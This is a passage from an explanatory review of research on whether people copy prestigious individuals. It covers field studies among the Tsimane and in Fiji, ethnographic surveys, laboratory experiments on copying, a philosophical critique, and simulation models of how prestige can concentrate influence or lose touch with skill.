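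In Fiji, the measures may instead have exaggerated the link between prestige and skill. One study found that women named as a *yalewa vuku*, or "wise woman", also tended to know more about medicinal plants, but it measured knowledge by how many people named each woman as a plant expert. If villagers assume that wise women know about plants, they will name the same women for both, whether or not those women know more than their neighbours. The association shows that villagers connect wisdom with plant knowledge, but not whether wise women's remedies are any better, which is what a learner needs to know.

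The Fijian research on yams, fishing and medicinal plants has the same weakness, because it relied on villagers' opinions of who was successful. The researchers used perceived success in one subject as a measure of prestige, to predict whom others would want to learn from in another. Jiménez and Mesoudi object that this assumes prestige carries over between subjects, which is disputed. Perceived success at fishing and growing yams predicted people's choice of teachers in other subjects much better than perceived plant knowledge did. The researchers in Fiji suggested that people rely more on age to choose a teacher when success is hard to see, as it is with medicinal plants.

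### Respect for skills that have lost their use

Even an accurate reputation can mislead a learner if the skill behind it is no longer useful. Tsimane society has changed quickly. *The evolutionary anthropology of political leadership* (Garfield, von Rueden and Hagen, 2019) reports that shamans once held important positions there because people believed they could deal with forest spirits. Shamanism disappeared under the influence of missionaries and the outside world, and villages now elect leaders who represent them to outside bodies, settle disputes and run meetings.

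In the village that von Rueden and colleagues studied, hunting was becoming less important. Good hunters were respected, but they had no more influence than other men over how a community meeting settled a dispute. Men with more schooling and better Spanish had more influence. Von Rueden and colleagues suggest that respect for hunters may be left over from a time when everyone depended on them. A boy who chose his teacher by asking whom people admired might then spend years learning to track animals, while influence in his village went to men who could deal with officials.

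The survey of important men fits this account. When Reyes-García and colleagues counted every nomination, including those for holding office, men born in the 1970s did especially well. The researchers thought this might be because missionaries had trained young men of that generation to speak both Spanish and Tsimane. So people may have named men as important for skills that had recently become useful, and as respected for older skills.

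This is a conjecture, because nobody measured respect in these villages before the change. The Tsimane could also have good current reasons to admire a man who brings home meat, while thinking that someone else is better at settling a quarrel. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to return over many years and see whether respect for hunters fades as hunting does. Jiménez and Mesoudi similarly argue that older people are good models while life stays much the same, but that when it changes quickly, their experience goes out of date and younger people may gain prestige instead.

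### Copying in the ethnographic record

Field reports by anthropologists cover far more societies than these studies do. Garfield, Hubbard and Hagen (2019), in *Evolutionary Models of Leadership*, searched a large database of such reports for passages about leaders. They checked each of 1,000 passages, covering 58 cultures, for evidence that followers feared the leader, respected him, sought his advice, copied him and so on.

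Expertise appeared in 265 passages, respect in 255 and giving counsel in 239, while fear appeared in 42 and aggression in 41. Most signs of dominance tended to occur together and separately from respect and expertise, much as they did in the ratings from Canada and Cornwall. The exceptions were physical strength and skill in fighting, which grouped with the signs of prestige. This suggests that people can admire a formidable man without fearing him.

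Only 18 passages described followers copying a leader. Even the passage that Garfield and colleagues quote from Radcliffe-Brown, about young Andaman men seeking a skilled hunter's favour, doesn't mention imitation. One of the 18 concerns character rather than skill. Among the Ganda of East Africa, a leader named Sir Apolo was known for religious austerity and strength of character, and the ethnographer judged that another leader, Nsibirwa, had largely modelled himself on Apolo. That is the kind of influence one would look for if admired people pass on values, but it is a single case and rests on an outsider's interpretation of two men's lives.

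These figures are about leaders, and many people worth copying never lead anything. But an earlier survey by Garfield and others looked for passages about learning in 23 hunter-gatherer societies, and only two of the 146 passages described people learning from someone because of that person's standing. In one, young Aleut men learned marksmanship, weather forecasting and other parts of sea hunting from recognised experts. In the other, Ojibwa girls learned to tan hides from women known for doing it well.

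Most of the other passages described young people learning from older ones. Garfield and colleagues take this as evidence that teaching relationships usually form between the young and their elders, and seldom between adults of different standing. Much of this is consistent with the theory, since novices are mostly young. A boy who attaches himself to the best hunter among his uncles is learning from both an elder and a respected man. An anthropologist who wrote only that he learned from his uncle would have omitted that the boy chose the best hunter.

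Garfield and colleagues also warn that a gap in the record may reflect what interested the anthropologists. Deference is easier to notice than copying. In one afternoon, a visitor can see a meeting fall silent for a respected man, but to tell whether a younger man has copied him, she would need to know how the younger man did things before.

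## Whether people copy prestigious individuals

In an experiment, researchers can control what learners know about each person they could copy and then record whom they copy, which isn't possible when observing a village meeting. Few researchers have tested prestige this way. Their experiments show that adults will follow other people's attention and choices when they have reason to think these reflect skill. It is less clear whether people do this more than is sensible.

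### Arrowheads that other players had looked at

In *Adult Learners in a Novel Environment Use Prestige-Biased Social Learning* (2012), Atkisson, O'Brien and Mesoudi asked 113 University of Missouri students to design arrowheads on a computer. Each student went on three seasons of 30 virtual hunts. A hunt earned up to 1,000 calories, depending on how closely the arrowhead's length, width, thickness and shape matched a hidden best design. Between hunts, students could keep the same arrowhead, change it by trial and error, which used up 167 calories, or look at other players' arrowheads, which used none.

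A student who looked at the others saw five arrowheads. Clicking on one showed how many seconds each of four other players had spent examining it. The student could check several arrowheads this way before opening one and copying any of its features. The viewing times stood in for prestige. The other players did not exist, and a computer had picked each time at random between zero and 20 seconds, so the times had nothing to do with how good the arrowheads were.

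Students still tended to open the arrowheads that others had supposedly looked at for longer. For four of the arrowheads, each extra second raised the odds that a student would choose that arrowhead over the fifth by 2.3%, 2.2%, 4.2% and 4.8%, but only the two larger effects were statistically significant. Over ten extra seconds, the smallest effect would raise the odds by about a quarter and the largest by about 60%.

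In the third season, students could also see hunting scores. If people use prestige only as a substitute for knowing who succeeds, the students should then have switched to the scores. Atkisson and colleagues compared how well viewing times and scores predicted the students' choices, using a measure of fit on which lower is better. The results were nearly equal, at 1,424.65 for viewing times and 1,425.87 for scores, and the researchers concluded that students had used both to the same degree.

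The comparison doesn't support that conclusion very well. Nobody fitted a model without either cue, so the tie could mean that both cues predicted choices well or that both predicted them badly. Because the viewing times were random, a model with both cues should have done clearly better than a model with only one if students had relied on both. It did hardly any better, even before the penalty for its extra complexity. It is also somewhat unclear what students could learn from the scores, because, as Atkisson and colleagues describe the screen, the scores belonged to the players who had been looking at an arrowhead, not to the player who had made it. The evidence that students followed viewing times therefore comes mainly from the first two seasons.

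Atkisson and colleagues suggest that students were used to relying on prestige in everyday life and kept doing so in the laboratory. Jiménez and Mesoudi think the first two seasons may have trained students to use viewing times, since students then had no other information about the other players. They propose repeating the experiment with scores available from the start. The students also had no reason to distrust the times. The researchers told them that the other players were real, and excluded from the analysis the 27% who later said they hadn't believed it. Anyone who believed it could reasonably suppose players spend longer looking at good arrowheads. The main analysis covers only about 19 choices per student, so they had few chances to discover otherwise.

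Students who copied an arrowhead had recently been doing worse, relative to their own season average, than students who looked at one without copying it. Students relied on viewing times about as much just after the best design changed as at other times.

### A quiz in which players earned their prestige

In *The emergence and adaptive use of prestige*, Brand, Heap and colleagues (2020) let prestige develop among real players. They recruited 269 people online and put them in 30 groups of up to ten. Each group answered 100 two-choice questions about geography, weights, languages and art. Players could answer a question themselves or press "Ask Someone Else" to use another player's answer. Anyone who got more than 85% right earned a $20 bonus, but nobody learned during the quiz whether a particular answer was right.

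For the first 40 questions, players in the ten control groups who asked for help saw only random identification numbers for the people they could copy. Players in the other 20 groups saw everyone's score so far, and they copied the highest scorer available 94.3% of the time. For the last 60 questions, players who asked for help had to choose between two kinds of information. One was always the measure of prestige, the number of times others had copied each person earlier. These counts reflected scores in the other 20 groups, but in the control groups they came from choices between random numbers and so did not indicate knowledge.

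Brand and colleagues estimated how strongly players preferred the copy counts, in log-odds. An estimate of zero means that players were equally likely to choose either kind of information.

| Condition | What the counts reflected | Alternative on offer | Log-odds of choosing the counts (89% interval) | Equivalent chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Random numbers | Random numbers | 1.57 (−0.22 to 3.45) | 83% (45% to 97%) |
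| Prestige | Scores | Random numbers | 3.15 (1.32 to 5.09) | 96% (79% to 99%) |
| Success | Scores | Scores | −3.62 (−5.47 to −1.81) | 3% (0.4% to 14%) |

Players almost always chose to see scores when they could, and otherwise turned to copy counts (how often each person had been copied) that reflected scores. In those two conditions, players who looked at the counts then copied the most-copied person available 97.6% of the time. Henrich and Gil-White's theory predicts these results.

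The control groups are harder to interpret because the experiment was too small to show whether their players were indifferent to useless information about who was popular or strongly preferred it. The best estimate is that they chose the meaningless counts 83% of the time, and the interval overlaps heavily with the one for the prestige groups. The results therefore don't clearly support Derex and colleagues' summary that people use prestige only when it is a reliable sign of success.

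Players asked for help on 9% of the later questions in the control groups, 13.5% in the prestige groups and 15% in the success groups. Average scores for the whole quiz were 66.9%, 69.7% and 69.5% respectively, and the differences were too uncertain to count as an improvement. Large differences were unlikely because players copied so little. But within the groups that had seen scores, players who copied more often scored higher.

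The quiz also shows that prestige depends on people being able to judge skill. In 16 of the 20 groups that saw scores, at least one person was copied more than ten times. That happened in only two of the ten control groups. The three best players in the experiment, who each scored over 90%, all happened to be in control groups and were copied only two, three and five times.

Before the main experiment, Brand and colleagues ran a different game in Finland, in which players guessed a hidden pattern. Players relied least on prestige when they could see other people's success for free. When they had to pay to see it, which is close to the novice hunter's position, they used prestige as much as when they had no other information.

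In *Trusting the experts*, Brand, Mesoudi and Morgan (2021) used the same quiz with 397 people to test whether prestige carries over between subjects. On a geography question, for example, players strongly preferred to know how often others had copied someone on geography rather than on all topics together. When the only alternative was a random number, they preferred to know how often others had copied the person on a different topic. This was sensible because people who did well on one topic in the earlier quiz also tended to do well on others (correlations between 0.24 and 0.6), though players had no way to calculate this. The preference for same-topic counts also fits Brand and Mesoudi's suggestion that respect in the Cornish groups was specific to an activity. More recently, *Human prestige psychology can promote adaptive inequality in social influence* (2026) measured people's sensitivity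 to prestige with judgements about coloured dots.

### Children who copy useless actions

If learners copy admired people in bundles, they should pick up useless habits along with useful ones. Psychologists can test this because young children often overimitate, meaning they copy steps that plainly achieve nothing. McGuigan (2013), in *The influence of model status on the tendency of young children*, showed five-year-olds an adult getting a reward out of a transparent puzzle box. Some of the adult's actions were necessary and others, such as removing a bolt, were not. Each child watched either the head teacher, the class teacher, a researcher the children had met the week before, or a stranger.

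Children copied the useless actions most often after watching the teachers. Jiménez and Mesoudi report that only the head teacher differed significantly from the two lower-ranking adults, and that rank had no effect on how often children copied the useful actions. They also note that the teachers were more familiar to the children and had authority over them. Familiarity can't easily explain why the head teacher had the clearest effect, since the children presumably knew their class teacher better. Authority is a more serious problem, because the theory is about voluntary deference, and a five-year-old who copies everything the head teacher does may simply be obeying.

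Chudek, Baron and Birch (2016), in *Unselective Overimitators*, avoided both problems by using adults whom the children didn't know. They showed 161 children aged two to seven videos of two adults. In some videos, bystanders watched one adult and ignored the other. In others, one adult won five stickers and the other won none. When asked questions such as who was smarter, the children favoured the adult who had drawn attention or won stickers, but they then copied the two adults' useless actions equally often. Older children copied more of these actions than younger ones but were no more selective.

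These children noticed the sign of prestige and drew a conclusion from it, but it didn't affect what they copied. That is evidence against a bias strong enough to shape everything a learner picks up. It isn't decisive, because visible success made no difference either, and because the devices were transparent, whereas copying in bundles is supposed to help when a learner can't see which steps matter. Chudek and colleagues suggest that children copy everything so that they can practise rarely seen actions at once, which would give them little reason to be choosy. Bystanders' attention can influence children in other tasks, as it did in an earlier experiment on children's preferences by Chudek, Heller and colleagues.

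### Quotations credited to famous people

Acerbi and Tehrani (2018), in *Did Einstein Really Say that?*, tested the effect of prestige using the names of people who were already famous. They collected 60 little-known quotations about love, friendship, money, success, science and literature, and credited each at random to a famous man, such as Albert Einstein, or to an invented name. For quotations about science, the famous name was a scientist's.

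In one experiment, 161 people chose between pairs of quotations on the same topic, one with a famous name and one with an unknown name. The famous name made no significant difference, even for science and literature. People's choices depended on the quotations themselves, and they mostly preferred the ones that another group had liked best without names attached. In another experiment, 190 people rated the same six quotations with either a famous or an unknown name. Ratings were higher with famous names, but not by enough to rule out chance, so fame could still have a small effect.

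Popularity had slightly more influence. When the researchers claimed that about three times as many people had chosen one of the two quotations, participants were somewhat more likely to choose it too, but the content of the quotations still mattered more.

Choosing a quotation takes no expertise, so according to the theory, people have little reason to rely on prestige when they do it. But Acerbi and Tehrani point out that people also lose nothing by choosing one, and that supporters of the theory often illustrate it with choices of this kind, such as buying the underwear that the basketball player Michael Jordan advertises. If the theory doesn't apply to quotations because anyone can judge them, it is hard to see why it should apply to underwear. Jiménez and Mesoudi raise two other doubts. Participants may have assumed that the unknown names belonged to important people they hadn't heard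 of, and liking a quotation isn't the same as learning it or passing it on. However, when Jiménez and Mesoudi later tested how well people passed on new and controversial arguments, the prestige of the source again made no difference.

Prestige sometimes influences judgements of art. Jiménez and Mesoudi describe an experiment by Verpooten and Dewitte in which people looked at portraits, sometimes after hearing that the portraits belonged to the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Hearing the museum's name had little effect on laypeople, but it made art experts appreciate the pictures more. If people rely on prestige mainly when they know little, the name should have influenced laypeople more than experts. Jiménez and Mesoudi suggest that the experts responded this way because the task mattered more to them and was still difficult for them.

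### Whether good sense explains the results as well

In most of these experiments, people followed prestige only when it was useful to them. Brand and colleagues think this flexibility supports the theory, since natural selection should have produced learners who use prestige only when it helps, but Chellappoo thinks it leaves the theory with little to explain.

She starts from the everyday view that people pursue their goals as well as they can with the information they have. Because this view explains so much of what people do, she puts the burden of proof on anyone who proposes a special bias. Conformity, as researchers in this field define it, already has to meet a similar standard.

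Chellappoo argues that a prestige bias has to be largely automatic if it is to explain more than the everyday view that people reason about whom to copy. People would find such a bias hard to notice or set aside. They would copy prestigious people even where prestige had nothing to do with skill, and would copy many of their habits, including ones that weren't useful. The experiments mostly show the opposite, since people pay attention to where prestige comes from and whether they need it as a guide. If defenders of the theory reply that the bias is flexible, the theory predicts only what a sensible person would do anyway. Chellappoo concludes that the evidence gives no clear grounds for preferring the theory, but she doesn't claim to have shown that people always reason about whom to copy.

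She also objects to how laboratory studies define prestige. In ordinary speech, a prestigious person is someone others respect for their achievements. In the arrowhead game and the experiments with children, prestige meant only that other people were watching. Chellappoo compares this to testing whether depression is linked to low serotonin after defining depression as low serotonin. The arrowhead players never saw anyone defer to anyone else. They read numbers next to an object and had to work out what they meant, which looks more like reasoning than instinct. They might also have been conforming, if they took a long viewing time to mean that other players were choosing that arrowhead.

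The comparison with serotonin goes too far. Defining depression as low serotonin guarantees a link between the two, but defining prestige as being watched doesn't guarantee that anyone will copy the person being watched. Chudek and colleagues used that definition and found that children copied the ignored adult's useless actions as much as the watched adult's. Atkisson and colleagues also said they were testing only one part of the theory, whether learners pay attention to signs of prestige. Chellappoo is right, though, that people who look where others are looking won't necessarily copy someone whom others respect.

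Chellappoo's argument about flexibility is harder to answer. In a 2019 review of the evidence, Jiménez and Mesoudi had already proposed narrower predictions. They expect people to rely on prestige more when it is closely related to success, when the task is difficult and matters to them, and when skill varies widely within the group. They also expect prestige in one subject to carry over to another when skill in the second is hard to see, or when general abilities such as intelligence make the same people successful at both. Chellappoo accepts that these predictions fit the evidence better, but says they explain less, because a sensible learner would behave in much the same way.

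However, defenders of the everyday view can easily make it fit the evidence afterwards. They can say that laypeople who weren't swayed by the name of the Museum of Modern Art were sensibly reporting their own taste, but they could have explained the opposite result as sensible trust in experts. Jiménez and Mesoudi at least predict what should change when a researcher makes a task harder or ties prestige more closely to success. To compete with those predictions, a defender of the everyday view would have to specify beforehand what people want, what they know and how far they should therefore rely on prestige.

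Chellappoo accepts that a group could come to share customs whether its members act from bias or for good reasons. For example, if everyone trusts their doctor and doctors agree, the same advice will spread. But part of the theory's appeal is that it explains how groups build up useful practices that nobody fully understands, such as the treatment of cassava. That explanation is much weaker if people adopt practices mainly because they have thought about them.

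### Attention, learned rules and rewards

There are other possibilities besides an automatic bias and deliberate reasoning. Chellappoo discusses two ways people might copy selectively, which the psychologist Cecilia Heyes distinguishes in *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018). People may pay closer attention to prestigious people and so learn more from them, without deciding to. Or they may take in what several people do and later apply a rule about whom to copy, such as "copy the boat builder with the largest fleet". Heyes thinks explicit rules of this kind are what make human culture unusual, and that people probably learn them from others instead of inheriting them genetically.

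Attention alone could produce a bias without any reasoning, which is the kind of bias Chellappoo says would be worth having a theory about. But attention can't explain all the evidence. In the eye-tracking study by Cheng and colleagues, viewers looked longer at dominant people as well as prestigious ones, so a learner guided only by attention might copy both equally readily. Attention also doesn't explain why quiz players deliberately chose to see scores when they could have looked at copy counts.

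Chellappoo doubts that explicit rules about whom to copy can easily be distinguished from ordinary intelligence. Someone who copies the owner of the largest fleet may simply have concluded that he builds the best boats. *Development of strategic social information seeking* describes an intermediate case, in which a learner can state a rule without understanding why it works. For example, a child might say that she copies the person everyone is watching, without knowing that people tend to watch those who know something. Stating a rule is therefore weak evidence that someone has reasoned it out. According to *Children transition from simple associations to explicitly reasoned social learning strategies*, children begin to reason about whom to copy between the ages of four and eight, so findings about young children may not apply to adults.

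People could also pick up rules for copying from their own experience of what pays. Schultner, Molleman and Lindström (2025), in *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies*, give the example of someone deciding whether to hunt rabbits or deer. The hunter values each option by adding up its features, each multiplied by a weight:

value of hunting rabbits = (size of the rabbit × weight on size) + (share of others hunting rabbits × weight on others)

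The weights change with results. If most people hunt rabbits and the hunter does well by joining them, the weight on other people's choices goes up. If joining them keeps turning out badly, the weight can fall below zero, and the hunter will start to avoid what others do. Because the weight applies to other people's choices in general, it also affects later decisions about things other than rabbits.

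In one experiment, 285 people repeatedly chose between coloured squares after seeing what others had chosen. For some participants the majority's choice usually paid best, and for others the minority's did. All of them then chose between two new colours. On the first of these choices, 92% of the people who had done well by following the majority followed it again, compared with 30% of those who had learned that the majority was usually wrong. A second experiment, with 244 people, had a similar result when participants saw other people's winnings instead of their choices.

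Schultner and colleagues did not use prestige as a cue in these two experiments, but people could learn to rely on it in the same way. Someone who has often benefited from following respected people might keep following them where it no longer helps. This would be a real bias, because it would go beyond what the situation justified, but it would come from experience rather than an evolved tendency to copy prestigious people. It would also explain how the arrowhead players could have brought this habit into the laboratory from everyday life.

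### Telling a bias from sensible inference

To detect a bias, researchers have to know how much a sensible person would copy. They could tell participants exactly how reliable each player is. Suppose one player gets 65% of questions right and another gets 75% right, but a random seating plan led people to copy the weaker player far more often, and participants know this. Someone who always follows the popular player will get about ten more questions wrong in every hundred than someone who follows the better one. If participants still favour the popular player, they are giving weight to popularity they know is meaningless.

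Some people would copy the popular but weaker player through carelessness, so the experimenters would need a comparison group in which the weaker player had a different irrelevant mark, such as a red badge. If people infer sensibly, they will ignore both popularity and badges, apart from occasional errors. If they have a prestige bias, popularity will mislead them more often than a badge does.

The quiz by Brand and colleagues comes fairly close to this test. Players in the success groups nearly always chose to see scores instead of copy counts, which is evidence against a strong bias in that setting. But they didn't see both together, so the experiment doesn't show what they would have done if a popular player had a lower score. In the control groups, players could have worked out that the counts were meaningless, because they had been choosing between random numbers themselves. If a larger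 experiment confirmed that 83% of them would still choose the counts, that would look like a bias. But they lost nothing by looking, and they may just have been curious. In a pilot version of the quiz, players were as interested in one another's hobbies as in who had been popular. Deducting a point for seeing the counts would show whether players valued them.

Researchers could also give people a second mental task while they choose. This should impair deliberate reasoning, but an automatic bias should persist or even grow stronger. *Limited evidence for executive function load impairing selective copying* reports a test of this kind, though not one about prestige. The extra mental work did little clear harm to people's ability to copy selectively in a simple task, where the best policy was to repeat choices that won and drop those that lost.

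Chellappoo accepts that evidence of prestige influencing people without their knowledge would count in favour of a bias. She mentions a survey in which Reddit users said other people's votes had little influence on their own, although earlier research had found that adding false votes to online content attracted more real ones. Those votes measured how popular the content was, not how much people respected its author. A closer test would be to show people the same advice from a respected person and from an unknown one, and ask them afterwards why they had followed it.

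Even a clear excess of copying wouldn't show that the bias had evolved. To separate an evolved tendency from a learned habit, researchers could give people a long series of choices in which following the most respected person usually loses money. A habit learned from rewards should fade about as quickly as people stop relying on any other misleading cue. If people at first trusted the respected person and an equally misleading coloured light the same amount, but took much longer to stop following the person, experience with rewards would be a less convincing explanation.

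## What happens when learners follow whoever others follow

In the quiz by Brand and colleagues, the copy counts came from the first 40 questions and then stayed fixed, but in a camp the count changes with every choice. When a young hunter attaches himself to an older man, the next newcomer sees a slightly bigger following and has slightly more reason to join it. Being copied raises a person's prestige, which leads more people to copy them. This can happen wherever people can see a record of earlier choices, such as a crowd around a hunter, a citation count or the online votes that some developers have used to select training text.

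*By Reverence, Not Fear* describes a version of this loop among the Big Men of Melanesia. Followers working under a Big Man's direction produce a surplus, which he shares, and his success attracts more followers. His wealth comes partly from his followers, so a newcomer who judged him only by his wealth would still be counting followers indirectly.

### How strongly learners favour the leader

The effect of the loop depends on how much more often learners choose a prestigious person than an ordinary one. Nakata and colleagues express this as a rule:

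chance of choosing a person = (that person's prestige)^ξ ÷ (sum of everyone's prestige^ξ)

The exponent ξ is the strength of the bias. Suppose three hunters have been copied 1, 2 and 5 times, and these counts are their prestige values.

| Power | Hunter with prestige 1 | Hunter with prestige 2 | Hunter with prestige 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 0.5 | 21.5% | 30.4% | 48.1% |
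| 1 | 12.5% | 25% | 62.5% |
| 2 | 3.3% | 13.3% | 83.3% |

At power 0, learners ignore prestige. At power 1, they choose whom to learn from in proportion to prestige, and at higher powers the most prestigious person gets more than a proportionate share of learners.

Each choice then changes the counts. The leading hunter starts with five of the eight copies, or 62.5%. At power 1, he has a 62.5% chance of getting the next one, so on average his share stays the same. At power 2, his chance is 83.3%, and his share rises on average to 64.8% after one choice. At power 0.5, his average share falls to 60.9%. As long as old copies count as much as new ones, a power above 1 tends to widen a lead and a power below 1 tends to narrow it.

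*Modelling cultural evolution* (2026) represents conformity in the same way, by raising the number of guests in each restaurant to a power, so the count is for a restaurant rather than a person.

### Fixed and changing prestige

Nakata and colleagues used their rule in two simulations of 100 people. Everyone had one of two customs, neither better than the other. In each of 1,000 rounds, everyone chose a person and copied that person's custom, and then a few people switched customs at random.

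In the first simulation, prestige was fixed, as if it came from a title or expensive clothes. Ten people had a prestige of 10 and the other 90 had a prestige of 1. Together, the ten receive 53% of all choices at power 1, but only 22% at power 0.4, the setting that Nakata and colleagues illustrate most fully. In the second simulation, everyone started with a prestige of 1, and after that a person's prestige was the number of times others had chosen them.

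When random switches were rare (one person in 2,000 per round), nearly everyone in both simulations shared one custom, and occasionally the other replaced it. When one person in 100 switched per round, neither custom took hold for long with fixed prestige. With changing prestige, one custom still dominated, but the group could abandon it suddenly. At power 1, more than 80% of the group sometimes changed custom in a single round. This happens because a switch by someone whom nearly everybody copies takes the whole group along, whereas a switch by one of ten equally prestigious people affects few others. Nakata and colleagues compare this to trends on social media, where influencers are powerful and people don't much mind which fashion they follow.

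They attribute the difference to how unequal prestige became, and suggest that fixed but very unequal prestige would have had a similar effect. They also report that prestige in the second simulation ended up concentrated on one person, which they consider unrealistic. This concentration is surprising because they only used powers up to 1, which shouldn't favour the leader so heavily.

The way they counted copies may explain it. At power 0.4, they describe prestige values of around 10 and infer that people were copying about ten individuals. That makes about 100 copies in total, which is one round of choices by 100 people, so the counts seem to cover only the latest round. If so, anyone whom nobody copies in one round drops to zero and can never be chosen again. The number of people who can be copied can then shrink but not grow, even if learners have no strong preference for the leader.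 In a real camp, a hunter whom everyone ignored for a season could still win followers later.

### When luck decides who leads

Neither custom was better in those simulations, so they can't show whether the loop helps good practices or bad ones. Egozi and Ram (2024), in *Prestige bias in cultural evolutionary dynamics*, included success as well. In their simulation, learners choose one after another, and each person's chance of being chosen is proportional to:

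α × (person's success) + (1 − α) × (number of learners who have already chosen that person)

Here α is the weight on success. Suppose two hunters have success scores of 1 and 0.9, and learners weight success and popularity equally. The first learner can judge only by success and picks the better hunter 53% of the time. If the first learner picks the worse hunter, the second will pick him too 66% of the time, because that one choice outweighs the difference in skill.

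If the first learner picks the better hunter, the second has a 69% chance of doing the same. Averaged over the first learner's two possible choices, the second learner's chance of picking the better hunter is still 53%, the same as if popularity had no effect. Egozi and Ram prove that this holds generally when all learners use the same weight. A person's expected number of followers depends only on success, but popularity makes the actual number vary far more.

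They show that the process is equivalent to a Pólya urn, a standard problem in probability. The urn starts with one red and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. Every final mixture is equally likely, so half the time one colour will make up more than three-quarters of the urn. An observer who saw only the final urn might easily think the more common colour had an advantage.

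According to Egozi and Ram, over generations success bias works like natural selection and prestige bias works like genetic drift, the random changes in how common a gene is that have most effect in small populations. In a population of 1,000 where success has a weight of 0.1, customs fluctuate as much as they would among about 100 people who ignored popularity. By their formula, a slightly better custom that starts with one person in 1,000 has about a 1% chance of eventually spreading to everyone if learners consider only success. The chance falls to about 0.16% when success has a weight of 0.1, and at a weight of 0.01 it is barely above the 0.1% chance of a custom with no advantage. The customs that do take over spread faster when popularity counts for more. In an environment that keeps changing, this faster spread even helps a custom that is worse most of the time, because it may take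 over during one of its good spells.

Learners get much closer to the best behaviour if the weight can change from one learner to the next. When Egozi and Ram let each learner use whatever weight would bring them closest to that behaviour, early learners relied on success and later ones increasingly on popularity. In their example, the average error fell to 0.046, compared with more than 0.74 when everyone used the same fixed weight. But to calculate the ideal weight, a learner would have to know what the best behaviour was and how close each person came to it, and a learner who knew that would have little need to copy. The error of 0.046 therefore shows the most that popularity could contribute in ideal conditions, and it depends on the first few learners having judged for themselves.

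### How standing loses touch with skill

People who gained followers through real skill can also keep them after the evidence of that skill is gone. Nakata and colleagues mention a simulation by Ihara in which people have fewer children because they put effort into gaining prestige, yet the habit spreads because others copy the prestigious. Boyd and Richerson had earlier argued that such a runaway process could spread extreme and harmful customs. As Nakata and colleagues point out, this work shows what happens after prestige stops matching success, but doesn't explain why it stops.

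Skinner (2019), in *First-order transition in a model of prestige bias*, describes one way it can happen without anyone being foolish or dishonest. A large number of candidates take an exam in every round. Their abilities never change, and each score is their ability plus some random error. After the first exam, the top 5% enter a prestige class, so at the start membership reflects ability as well as the exam can measure it. From then on, evaluators combine each new score with what they believe about the candidate's class:

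estimated ability = class average + weight × (exam score − class average)

The weight evaluators give a score depends on how much they think members of the class differ. If they think the members are nearly all alike, they will treat an unusual score as a fluke and give it little weight. This is sensible if their picture of the class is accurate. If they get to know the members after each round and correct that picture, some candidates keep moving in and out of the class.

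A problem arises when evaluators treat their own earlier estimates as facts. Because they pulled every estimate towards the class average, the estimates differ less than the class members do. The evaluators will therefore conclude that the members are more alike than they are, trust the next exam less, and pull the next estimates even closer together.

The outcome depends on how precise the exam is. If the typical error is 0.1, where 1 is the typical spread of ability among all candidates, the weight on the exam settles at about 93%. If the error is 0.3 and evaluators start with an accurate picture of the class, Skinner's simplified formula gives a weight of 61% in the first round, then 48%, 37%, 26% and 14%, and the weight keeps falling towards zero. The outcome changes abruptly at an error of about 0.215. Above that, it becomes almost impossible for candidates of any ability to enter or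 leave the prestige class.

The evaluators in this example aren't choosing whom to copy, but a camp could judge a famous hunter in much the same way. It could put a bad month down to luck because of his reputation, then count that month as part of his good record. Hunting returns are also a very imprecise measure of skill. Skinner notes that even a little new information about people's true abilities in each round would keep the weight from falling to zero.

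There is some evidence that prestige affects judgement in science. Skinner cites an experiment at an academic conference in which one committee could see who had written each paper and another could not. The committee that saw the names was 1.6 to 2.1 times as likely as the other to accept a paper whose authors were famous or worked at prestigious institutions. The experiment does not show that evaluators' reliance on prestige grows from round to round.

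Prestige can also help a weak idea last without anyone deferring to its source. *Prestige drives epistemic inequality in the diffusion of scientific ideas* (2018) reports simulations in which ideas spread between universities only through the hiring of academics. Good ideas lasted about equally long wherever they started, but weaker ones lasted much longer if they came from a prestigious university. Such universities have more former students on other faculties and are more central in the hiring network. The persistence of a weak idea from a prestigious university is therefore weak evidence that people admired its source.

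### Popularity and accuracy side by side

All these simulations assume some strength of prestige bias. Thomas Morgan, Robin Watson and colleagues measured it in *Human prestige psychology can promote adaptive inequality in social influence*, published in February 2026. They first simulated 400 equally skilled people who copied one another's beliefs, using a rule much like Nakata and colleagues'. Influence was spread fairly evenly at low powers but became very uneven above about 1.25. At 1.5 and above, the whole population followed one person, unless people gave less weight to those further away.

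They then recruited 800 people online and put them in 80 groups of ten. In each of 50 trials, participants saw 80 blue and yellow dots for one second and judged which colour was more common. The majority colour always had 42 dots, and participants were right about 65% of the time. In the last 40 trials, after making their own judgement, they had to choose a member of the group and copy that person's answer. They earned money for both answers.

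To help them choose, participants saw a table showing how many times others had copied each group member so far. It also showed each member's accuracy, without copying, over the last one, three, five or ten trials, depending on the group. The researchers removed names and shuffled the rows every time, so nobody could keep following the same person from memory.

Morgan and colleagues estimated the power for prestige at 2.76 (95% interval 2.61 to 2.91), from 20,035 choices by 638 participants. For the three hunters with prestige values of 1, 2 and 5, that would give shares of about 1%, 7% and 92%. These shares cover only the part of participants' choices that depended on prestige, because participants also considered accuracy. Prestige counted for less when the accuracy figures were better. It had 3.35 times the weight of accuracy when participants saw only the last trial, 0.70 times with three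 trials, and about 0.4 times with five or ten.

Influence became very unequal. The researchers measured the inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone is copied equally often and 1 if one person gets all the copying. It averaged 0.47, whereas random copying in a full group of ten would have produced about 0.1. In many of the groups, one or two people shaped most decisions, according to *From leadership to influencers*, Arizona State University's news article about the study.

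Popularity wasn't the only cause of the inequality. The coefficient was 0.51 both in the groups that relied most on prestige and in those that saw ten trials of accuracy and relied on prestige least. Counting only the effect of accuracy, someone with nine right out of ten carried about 14 times as much weight in participants' choices as someone with eight. A group can therefore become very unequal because everyone separately follows the best performer, even if popularity attracts no extra followers.

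Popularity reflected skill better in groups that saw more trials. In groups that saw ten trials, a participant who was one standard deviation more accurate than the group average had about 50% more prestige. In groups that saw only one trial, the difference was about 8%, and the researchers couldn't rule out that there was none. Several poor performers in the one-trial groups gained large followings. People relied on popularity most in these groups, even though it was the poorest guide to skill there. They may still have been right to do so, since accuracy on a single trial is also a poor guide.

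### Why the quiz gave a different result

In the earlier quiz, people who could see scores almost never asked for copy counts. Participants in the dot experiment used copy counts even when they could see accuracy, but the information available in the two experiments was very different.

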